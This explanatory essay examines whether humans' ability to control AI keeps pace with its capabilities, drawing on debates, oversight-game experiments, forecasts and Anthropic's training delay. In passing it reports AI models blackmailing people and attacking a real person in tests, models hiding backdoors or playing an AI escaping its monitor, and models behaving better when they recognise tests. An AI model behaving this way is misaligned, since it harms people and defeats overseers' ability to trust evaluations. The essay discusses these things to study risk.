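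Nate Soares (2023) disagreed in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, writing that there is a huge gap between having a model's numbers and understanding what they do. He thought that researchers probably could understand models eventually, but that they would learn how to make models more capable long before they learned how to align them. For example, they might find duplicated work inside the network, and somebody would use such discoveries straight away.

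Soares also doubted that the first good theory of how AI systems think would still hold once they became much more capable. Newton's mechanics passed centuries of tests but failed for objects moving close to the speed of light. Physicists could learn from that failure and try again, but he feared people would not get a second attempt with a superintelligence.

Pope replied that Soares had misread the essay. The white-box argument is about changing a model, and gradient descent works even if the person using it has no idea how the model functions. He and Belrose also meant that a model would easily adopt human values as the basis of its decisions, not just know what they are, so an AI would become aligned before it could destroy civilisation.

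Pope's correction is fair, and it answers part of the objection. Anthropic didn't need to understand every number in Claude to stop the blackmail. But gradient descent needs a score, and can only move a model towards what that score rewards. If graders can't tell an honest report from a convincing false one, training may make the model more likely to write false ones. Claude 4 had also received little safety training in situations like the blackmail test, and having access to its numbers didn't help anyone notice the gap.

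The evidence for Pope's prediction about values is mixed. Language models pick up a great deal of human morality, but Mythos 5 continued an attack that it could correctly describe as harmful to a real person.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might come to resemble the brain, asked whether these advantages would last. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), he wrote that much of Pope and Belrose's optimism, and much pessimism too, seemed plausible for systems trained like today's language models. But he expected the most powerful AI to work differently. It might learn continuously, as a person does, so that its parameters changed while it worked. A laboratory could test such a system thoroughly, but the results would be open to question as soon as the system learned something new.

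Belrose denied that the argument depended on language models. She wrote that developers could let a system learn during the experiments and watch what happened, and that the method would work for any AI they trained by adjusting its numbers directly. Such experiments would catch changes that follow a common pattern, but they would be less help with a system that spent a year in one company's offices and learned things no experimenter had thought of.

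### A solution that people might not use

Even a perfect method of control protects people only if developers use it. Byrnes thought a catastrophe likely even assuming an easy technical solution existed. Someone who badly wants to win a war or get rich may decide that the best way is to build an AI that wants the same thing just as badly. Others may think it wrong to build minds that exist only to serve, and some may trust a safeguard that doesn't work. He argued that some AI systems would eventually seek power outside anyone's control.

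Belrose replied that well-behaved people have kept dangerous ones more or less under control for thousands of years, and that good AI systems should be able to do the same with bad ones. History only partly supports this. Police catch most murderers, but conquest and slavery lasted for centuries because the people responsible were often stronger than those who objected.

Competition makes it more tempting to skip precautions. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning of a real risk that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means for everyone to slow down together.

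Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also encourage caution. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may work for precautions that help with recruitment, but is less likely to work for a precaution that makes a company lose its lead.

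### What it means for control to keep pace

All these arguments can be right about progress and people can still end up less safe, because AI also becomes harder to control as it improves. Control "scales" with AI only if the ability to steer AI grows at least as fast as AI's capabilities.

Suppose an AI system can do damage in 100 ways, and its developers know how to prevent 90 of them. Each year the number of ways doubles, while the number developers can prevent grows by 80%.

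| Year | Ways to do damage | Ways developers can prevent | Left over | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 1 | 200 | 162 | 38 | 81% |
| 2 | 400 | 292 | 108 | 73% |
| 3 | 800 | 525 | 275 | 66% |

After three years, the developers can prevent nearly six times as many kinds of damage as at the start, and they could truthfully announce record progress every year. But the number of kinds they can't prevent has grown from 10 to 275.

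A modest change in the growth rate reverses the result. If the developers' ability grew by 120% a year, they could prevent every kind of damage by the second year. LeCun and Pope give good reasons to expect control to grow rapidly, but neither shows that it will grow faster than capability. These numbers are invented, and some real dangers matter far more than others, so settling the question requires measurements.

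### Weak models overseeing strong ones

Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, with AI's help. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how its success depends on the abilities of the overseer and the system being overseen. They had language models play four games in which one side, the Guard, tries to stop the other, the Houdini, from subverting that oversight.

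- In Mafia, five villagers have to work out which player is secretly eliminating the others.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and the Guard has to choose the correct one.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malicious fault in a program, and the Guard inspects the code.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI that is trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays the system that monitors it. A third model narrates the story and decides whether the AI got out.

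Engels and colleagues gave each model a rating for each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

The Guard has a one in two chance of winning when its rating equals Houdini's, and a one in eleven chance when Houdini is 400 points ahead. General ability is measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A 400-point gap there means people prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

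In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, greater general ability improved the Guards more than the Houdinis, which is encouraging for LeCun's idea of matching a powerful AI with an equally powerful overseer. In Backdoor Code, it improved the Houdinis more. The smarter Houdinis were more likely to produce a working fault, but they were no better at hiding one.

The harder problem is overseeing a system more capable than any model people already trust. Belrose and Pope expect each generation of controllable AI to help control the next, and Engels and colleagues calculated how well such a chain might work. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees one that is stronger still, so the chain works only if every step succeeds.

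Suppose a game favours the Guard by 400 points when both sides have the same general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill. A Houdini with 400 points more general ability cancels the advantage, so a single round of oversight succeeds half the time. With an intermediate model halfway between them, the Guard has a 200-point advantage in each of two rounds. It wins each about 76% of the time, and both about 58% of the time. A third round would slightly lower the chance of winning them all, because it adds another chance to fail. If the game favours neither side at equal ability, adding rounds only lowers the chance of success.

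Engels and colleagues used the ratings from their games to estimate the chance that oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability, given the best number of rounds for each game.

| Game | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is much higher than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time, whereas a player acting at random would almost never win the other games. The estimates fall further as the gap grows.

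These are poor odds for supervising anything dangerous, but they don't predict what will happen with a real superintelligence. The researchers told the models to play villains, and pretending to escape in a story is much easier than escaping. The faults the models hid in code were often obvious to humans. Developers can also keep the gap below 400 points by training models in smaller steps, as in gradual engineering.

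Repeated oversight has to be extremely reliable. If each round independently has a probability p of failing, the chance of getting through n rounds without a failure is (1 − p)^n. With a 1% risk per round and one round a month, people would be more likely than not to lose control within six years, assuming that every failure is permanent.

The chain also needs trustworthy models, not just contained ones. Suppose developers can't make a model trustworthy but can watch it closely enough to stop it doing damage. They may still get plenty of useful work from it, but they can't safely put it in charge of the next model.

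### Better scores and better test-takers

Pope wrote in 2023 that each of OpenAI's assistants up to GPT-4 had been more robustly aligned than the one before, and saw no strong reason for the trend to reverse. Anthropic's recent results mostly fit that prediction. Its newer models stopped blackmailing people in the original test and were less likely to begin an attack in replays of the July incident.

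By contrast, each newer OpenAI model attacked outsiders more often than the one before in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking contests. However, the latest model, GPT-6 Astra, usually recognised that its surroundings were fake.

If models can recognise tests, a fall in measured misbehaviour is hard to interpret. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 10% of tests, researchers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 18%. If its successor recognises 95% of tests but is otherwise the same, they will measure 1%, even though the successor behaves no better in real use.

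Belrose and Pope argued that developers have an advantage because they completely control what a model sees. Soares replied that an AI would have many ways to tell a simulation from a real opportunity. His objection still holds up, even though Mythos 5 mistook a real person for a simulated one, rather than the reverse. Records of real use are a better guide to a model's behaviour than another simulated opportunity to misbehave, provided someone notices the misbehaviour in them.

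### AI systems that help with alignment research

If AI can speed up alignment research as much as it speeds up other work, control has a better chance of keeping pace with AI's capabilities. Amodei expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

AI models already do part of this work. They wrote the stories and articles in the experiment on good and bad examples, and one simulated the internet when the UK AI Security Institute replayed the July attack. Claude has also measurably helped to align other models, since Anthropic's conversations for training them not to blackmail worked well only after Claude had rewritten the answers.

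In all these cases, people chose the question, designed the experiment and judged the result. It would be much riskier to leave the judging to a model whose own alignment was in doubt. Capability research is easier to hand over to AI, because a computer can check whether a program runs faster or a proof is correct. It is much harder to check whether a model would stay honest if it had more power.

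Speeding up capability and control research equally doesn't close the gap either. If AI doubled the pace of both kinds of progress in the invented example, it would take 18 months instead of three years for the developers to face the 275 dangers they couldn't prevent. To close the gap, AI has to speed up control more than capability, and Soares expects the reverse.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes his explanation that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" for the next generation of models. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei wrote that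 no incident had prompted the decision.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that include alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company was prepared to extend the delay. Amodei considered a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

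The decision is evidence of how one developer, with more information than outsiders have, judges whether the ability to steer AI is keeping up with its capabilities. Anthropic thought its methods were not yet good enough for the model it was about to train, which counts against the idea that control improves automatically. But it also thought a few more weeks of work would help. Amodei rejects the view that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster, and believes the right choices can make the risks very small.

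Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. The announcement also came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when a reputation for caution could be valuable, though investors don't usually reward a company for delaying its next product.

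Forecasters at the AI Futures Project used a model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though they think the true figure is slightly higher (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is delayed.

Amodei announced a second measure that may matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026)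 uses the same group's forecasting model and finds that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. During each wait, researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Amodei has also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Gould and Bostock estimate that the 60-day version would gain about four months, well short of the year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and probably an agreement with China. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he wrote that Amodei was offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the driver ought to stop.

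These forecasts estimate only how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive, not how much better people would be at controlling them by then. If the 100 employees who changed jobs make real progress on alignment, their move could matter more than the delay. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but he didn't say what evidence would persuade it.

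## Whether a worst case can be ruled out in advance

Some chance of failure will remain however good people become at steering AI, and part of the dispute is about how small that chance has to be. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019), Bengio wrote that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability that people could solve the alignment problem, while Russell was unwilling to take such a risk with humanity's existence.

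The figure was Bengio's own, and neither LeCun nor Zador gave one. A 0.1% chance of failure would be very low for an exam but unacceptable for airline flights, because about 100 airliners would crash every day. Roughly 8.2 billion people are alive, so a 0.1% chance that all of them will die is an expected loss of more than eight million lives. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) similarly writes that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

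Bengio's diagnosis covers only part of the disagreement, because LeCun also denied that there was a high risk of building an existential threat by accident. He wrote that such threats "have to be explicitly designed as such".

### The burden of proof

Sceptics often reply that nobody can prove a negative. The philosopher Bertrand Russell made the classic version of this point in 1952. If he claimed that a china teapot too small for any telescope to see was orbiting the Sun, people could not prove him wrong, but they would have no reason to believe him, so the person who makes a claim has to supply the evidence for it.

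In Popular Science, Pinker wrote that no one can prophesy that a cataclysm will never happen, and that he was offering no such assurance. He objects that there is no limit to the disasters people can imagine. Scientists and technologists have thought of more and more ways for the world to end, including robots that enslave people, self-copying nanobots, and teenagers who brew a deadly virus. If each story counted as a danger until somebody disproved it, people would never finish disproving them.

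Russell's teapot is a good model for deciding what to believe, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim. Societies often use a different rule when they decide what to allow. A company that wants to sell a new drug has to show that it is acceptably safe, and patients don't have to prove that it is harmful. The company carries the burden because it creates the risk, makes money from it and knows the most about the product. By the same reasoning, a company that builds a powerful AI agent should give the public evidence that the agent is safe, although anyone who predicts an AI takeover should still give an argument for that prediction.

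LeCun thought in 2019 that it was too early to ask for such evidence. He wrote that until somebody had at least a hint of a design for autonomous AI, the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels". That objection was reasonable when there was nothing to examine, but companies now sell agents, and outsiders can ask what tests those agents have passed.

Nobody can reasonably demand proof that the risk is zero, since no bridge or vaccine could meet that standard. Regulators ask for good evidence that the risk is low enough. Gowers makes a similarly modest demand of people who dismiss the danger. He hopes that anyone who relies on the first objection that comes to mind will at least learn how others have answered it and find a reply to those answers.

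### What a clean test record shows

The obvious way to show that a system is safe is to test it many times. If it passes n independent tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n.

The rule comes from asking how often a system could fail and still pass every test by luck. If the system has a probability p of failing each test, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. For example, a system that fails once in 1,000 uses on average has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure.

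If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the results show only that its failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. If customers then use the system a million times a day, those results are consistent with up to 1,000 failures a day. That may be tolerable when a failure means a badly worded email. But suppose a failure would be a catastrophe, and people want to expect no more than one a century. At a million uses a day, a century contains about 36.5 billion uses, so the developers would need about 110 billion clean tests, equal to 300 years of customer use.

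Anthropic's search of its own records was much larger than any staged test, and it found no incident as severe as the known ones among the 9.2 million transcripts it examined closely. If each transcript counts as an independent test, and the search would have caught every serious case, such incidents probably occur in fewer than about one in three million transcripts. At a million similar sessions a day, one could still happen every three days.

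The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Ten thousand runs of nearly the same scenario provide little evidence about a different one, and models may behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. A model that is unable to take over the world will pass every test of whether it would do so, so its record is weak evidence about a successor that is able to.

In other fields, engineers use theory to reduce the number of tests they need. They don't have to drive 110 billion lorries over a new bridge, because they know how steel behaves and can calculate the load at which it will bend. A similar theory of trained AI systems, if correct, could justify much more confidence than testing alone.

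### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

In "Probing the Improbable" (2010), the philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg examined what happens when experts calculate that a disaster is extremely unlikely. The calculation gives the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Anyone deciding what to do also has to allow for a mistake in the argument:

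P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a company argues that its new AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. Outside reviewers find the argument convincing but think there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious mistake. If it does, they put the chance of disaster at one in 1,000.

- The sound case contributes 0.99 × 0.000001, or about one in a million.
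- The flawed case contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or ten in a million.

The total is about 11 in a million, 11 times the company's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the company refined its calculation until it gave one in a billion, the total would still be about ten in a million. A second safety argument, based on different assumptions, would help far more. If each argument had a 1% chance of being wrong and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong only once in 10,000 cases.

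Experts have underestimated dangers before. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about six megatons. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction, but it did, and the yield was 15 megatons. The fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

The same reasoning applies to the philosophical arguments about AI. Suppose someone is 95% sure that sceptics are right to see no route from useful power to catastrophic power, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if the sceptics are wrong. The overall risk is then at least 0.5%, five times the level Bengio thought would satisfy LeCun. To get down to 0.1%, this person would have to be 99% sure that the sceptics are right, which is a lot of confidence to place in a philosophical argument.

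Pessimists also have to allow for mistakes in their arguments, which lowers very high estimates just as it raises very low ones. If an argument implies that catastrophe is 95% likely but has an even chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is flawed, the overall risk is 48%.

### Particle colliders and cosmic rays

Pinker's list of exotic dangers in Popular Science includes two from a 2003 book by the astrophysicist Martin Rees. A particle collider might create a black hole that swallows the Earth, or a "strangelet", a lump of unusual matter that converts everything it touches into more of itself. Physicists took these ideas seriously enough to check them.

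Their main evidence was that cosmic rays, which are particles from space, have been striking the Earth and the Moon for more than four billion years without destroying either. Some of these particles arrive with far more energy than any collider can produce. In that time, their collisions have amounted to the whole programme of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva repeated many thousands of times.

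One objection was that anything a cosmic ray creates will be moving very fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while a collider could produce a black hole slow enough for the planet to capture. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered this by pointing to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are so dense that they would stop even a fast-moving black hole of the dangerous kind. Astronomers can see many such stars that have survived for a very long time. This meant the case for safety no longer depended on a single theory about black holes.

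It is hard to find an equivalent for AI. LeCun suggested one, writing that humanity has long experience of correcting "super-human" entities, by which he meant corporations and governments. But he added that correction occasionally fails, and that these failures are a more immediate existential threat than AI. Corporations are also made of people, who get tired, leak secrets and refuse orders.

The rise of human intelligence is another natural experiment, and its results for other species are not reassuring. Gorillas, for example, survive largely where people let them. Pinker would fairly object that humans evolved to compete. The example therefore neither proves nor rules out that machines would treat people the same way.

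Astronomers have found no sign of machines spreading across the galaxy, which is also some evidence against the worst case. But this is informative only if other civilisations have built advanced AI, and nobody knows whether other civilisations exist. Even if some have built it, an AI might destroy its makers without spreading across the galaxy.

The daily use of AI by more than a billion people is the best experiment available, but it covers only existing systems. The collider argument worked because cosmic rays were more extreme than anything the physicists planned to do, whereas the next AI model is usually more capable than any that people have experience with.

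### A long record of failed prophecies

Sceptics can also point to history. In Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017), Shermer wrote that apocalyptic predictions had a "zero percent historical success rate". In his 2026 article, he describes the end of the world as "always near but never here". Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) puts AI last in a series that includes nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming.

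Some past predictions of catastrophe now look embarrassing. Bertrand Russell told Playboy in 1963 that the odds were about three to one against humanity surviving the century, according to *DONT PAUSE AI RESEARCH*. Five years later, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. The political scientist John Mueller (2026) adds in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* that Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, declared in 1979 that the world was moving towards a nuclear war that nothing could prevent.

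This record is limited as evidence about extinction because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction. If 1,000 planets like Earth each had a 50% chance of losing their inhabitants within a century, about 500 would survive, and historians on all of those would find that every prediction of extinction had failed. They would find the same if the risk had been zero.

The weakness affects only predictions of extinction. Famines, oil shortages and most nuclear wars would leave plenty of survivors, so failed predictions of them do count as evidence that clever pessimists tend to underestimate how well people adapt. The record of extinction predictions is also shorter than it looks. Torres (2026), in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, writes that for nearly all of Western history, virtually everyone believed humanity could not be destroyed.

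People may have averted some disasters partly by listening to warnings. Pinker points out that the world has cut its nuclear arsenal by 85%. Mueller approvingly quotes a newspaper editorial's argument that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. That is encouraging, but somebody still has to persuade society to restrain it.

Mueller also complains that today's pessimists can't be proved wrong. If humanity is still here in ten years, those who gave a 10% chance of extinction can say they were 90% right. One such forecast is indeed nearly impossible to refute, though a long series of them can be tested. If 30 independent dangers each had a 10% chance of striking, there would be about a 4% chance that none of them did. Thirty failed warnings would therefore be good evidence that the people who gave them exaggerate. They would be weaker evidence about the thirty-first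 danger if it differed from the others in an important way.

Optimists have made bad forecasts too. One reason Shermer gave for calm in 2017 was that AI was developing slowly, which he said left plenty of time to build in safeguards. Pinker doubted in 2023 that AI would improve exponentially, as Alexander reminds him. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress. Bad forecasts about the speed of AI remove that reason for calm, though they do not make a takeover any likelier.

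### Multiplying a chain of premises

Shermer also argued in 2017 that every story of AI doom depends on a long series of conditions, any of which might fail. He quoted the robotics professor Alan Winfield, who listed five. People would have to build an AI equal to a human, the AI would have to understand how it works, improve itself into a superintelligence and start consuming resources, and people would have to fail to pull the plug. The probability of the whole series depends less on the number of conditions than on how likely each one is. If each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones hold, the series has a probability of about 3%. If each has a 90% chance, the probability is 59%.

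Carlsmith did this calculation for his six premises in 2021. Each percentage assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He therefore put the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. In 2022 he revised this to more than 10%.

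Small changes in the inputs make a large difference to the result. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises raises the total to 12%, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to about 2%. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance that alignment will prove so difficult is 30%, 40% or 50%, yet doubts of that size are enough to span most of the gap between Belrose and Pope's estimate and Hubinger's.

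Critics also argue that splitting an argument into steps makes its overall probability artificially low. People hesitate to give any single step a probability of 98% or 99%, and six steps at 80% each come to only 26%. They may also forget that the later steps become more likely if the early ones happen. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

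The same trick can make survival look unlikely. One could say that humanity will stay safe only if researchers solve alignment, every leading company uses the solution, no government removes it, thieves don't steal an unsafe model, and so on. Six such conditions at 80% each would give a 26% chance of survival. Listing the steps helps people see where they disagree, but the resulting probability can be small or large depending on how someone divides up the future. Winfield's list also describes only one route to disaster. If there were ten separate routes, each with a 3% chance, the chance of at least one leading to disaster would be 26%.

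### Estimates side by side

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, that compared the estimates of experts on various dangers with those of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants forecast the risks, explained their reasons and tried to persuade each other. Those who succeeded earned money, but few people changed their minds.

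The Forecasting Research Institute later surveyed a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives estimates by the experts and by four leading AI models of the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences.

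| Source of the estimate | Date | Method | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 2021 | Product of six judgements | Loss of power that destroys humanity's potential, by 2070 | About 5%, later above 10% |
| Experts in the tournament | 2022 | Median after debate | Extinction through AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Median after debate | Extinction through AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
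| Belrose and Pope | 2023 | Personal judgement | Extinction through AI | About 1% |
| AI researchers | 2024 | Survey | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent loss of power | At least 10%, according to over half |
| Panel of AI experts | Mid-2026 | Median of a survey | Catastrophe caused by AI | 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
| Four AI models | September 2026 | Median of their forecasts | Catastrophe caused by AI | 6% by 2050, 12.3% by 2100 |
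| Hubinger | September 2026 | Personal judgement | Death of all humans within ten years | Above 10% |

The estimates concern different events, so they are hard to compare directly, but Hubinger's is far more pessimistic than the 2026 panel's. He gives a higher probability to the death of everyone within a decade than the median expert gives to the death of a tenth of humanity by the end of the century. Alexander is even more pessimistic, having put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, according to Pinker.

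The risk depends a lot on how fast AI develops. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow until 2030, and at 5% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030.

The way a question is asked can matter even more. A reader of the tournament's results noticed that the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when researchers asked for odds ("1 in X") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among the forecasters, who were used to such questions or had already formed a view. But nobody had tested that, and even a much weaker effect could turn an estimate of 3% into a fraction of 1%.

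The participants may not have been typical either. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members worry a good deal about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. Across all the settled questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who had predicted the near future well were no more or less worried about extinction than the rest. The experts'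 better forecasts about AI progress therefore do not show that they are also right about extinction.

A later project had 22 people who disagreed about AI work on the question together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The worried group's estimate was more than 160 times the sceptical group's, though both had access to the same evidence.

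### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. Forecasters can normally justify a probability from past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, or from theory, as astronomers do when they use the laws of motion to calculate an asteroid's path. There are no past extinctions by AI to count and no established theory for calculating the risk, so forecasters have only their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government should give people better reasons than a guess when it restricts what they may do.

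They add that nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at judging very rare events. If one person gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it doesn't happen, both get almost the same score under standard scoring methods, although the first estimate was 100 times the second. It would take hundreds of similar forecasts to show which person was better, and that isn't possible for human extinction, which can happen only once.

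Other critics made the same complaint after Hubinger's post. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that a percentage from the head of a research team sounds like an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, thinks the figure lends authority to an otherwise wild claim. Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins, 2026, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*).

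The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, doubts that even an accurate probability of catastrophe would help much. He describes a mainframe maker that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not ask whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. A government that knew the exact probability of disaster would still have to find out what kind of disaster to prepare for.

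These criticisms are strong against anyone who treats 10% as a measurement, but they apply equally to 0.12% and to a sceptic who confidently says "no" but declines to give a number. A government that ignores the estimates is still making a judgement, because if it does nothing, it is acting as though the danger were too small to be worth reducing. It might do better to work with a range and ask whether a policy makes sense at both ends.

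Forecasts of smaller harms are easier to check. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an event caused by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. If such events happen early and often, or never happen, forecasters will learn something about the larger risk. They may not learn enough to settle the disagreement about extinction, which divided the most and least worried participants in the 2022 tournament even though they largely agreed about the near future.

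### Pascal's mugging

Anyone who multiplies probabilities by stakes faces a puzzle that Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a much larger sum. Pascal thinks the mugger is very unlikely to keep his word. The mugger raises the offer until the reward multiplied by its probability is worth more than the wallet. Someone who decides by this calculation has to hand over the wallet, to this mugger or to anyone else who promises enough.

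The philosopher Don Howard objects to fears of an AI apocalypse on the grounds that if people assign infinite negative value to the end of humanity, even the slightest probability of it outweighs everything else. They could then justify any sacrifice to prevent it, he argues, whether the supposed threat was AI, a particle collider, a virus or a malevolent teapot.

The problem largely disappears if the stakes are finite. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. With 8.2 billion people alive, it saves 82,000 lives on average, at about $120,000 each, which is far less than American regulators are willing to spend to save a life. If it lowers the chance by only one in a billion, it saves about eight lives at more than $1 billion each, and the money would do more good elsewhere. The problem returns when philosophers also count everyone who might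 live in the future. If there could be ten million billion future lives, even a reduction of one in a billion would save ten million people on average.

Most estimates of AI risk are much higher than that. The sceptical group in the adversarial collaboration gave 0.12%, or about one in 800, and someone with that estimate can't dismiss the risk as a Pascal's mugging. But a large risk doesn't make every measure against it worthwhile, because even when the risk is 10%, a particular measure can lower it only slightly or even raise it.

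Caution also leads to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in 100, a year's delay would mean about 600,000 more deaths. To make up for that, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about one in 14,000. People who share Amodei's view of what an extra year of research could achieve will think this is easy to do, while those who expect the delay to give a less careful developer the lead will think it makes extinction more likely.

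"Better safe than sorry" does not settle how to respond to a possible worst case. The best-known statement of the precautionary principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This answers people who want proof before they act, but it does not specify which measures are cost-effective. Shermer gives a reason to put special weight on irreversible harm when he writes that progress mostly comes in small steps, while regress can come in "one colossal calamity". By contrast, people can usually resume a technology that they delayed by mistake.

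### Measures that both sides could accept

The two sides disagree less about policy than one would expect from their estimates. Robbins observes that Pinker and Alexander both consider AI dangerous, want governments to regulate it, and reject a ban. The resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer would also help against several of the disasters that pessimists fear.

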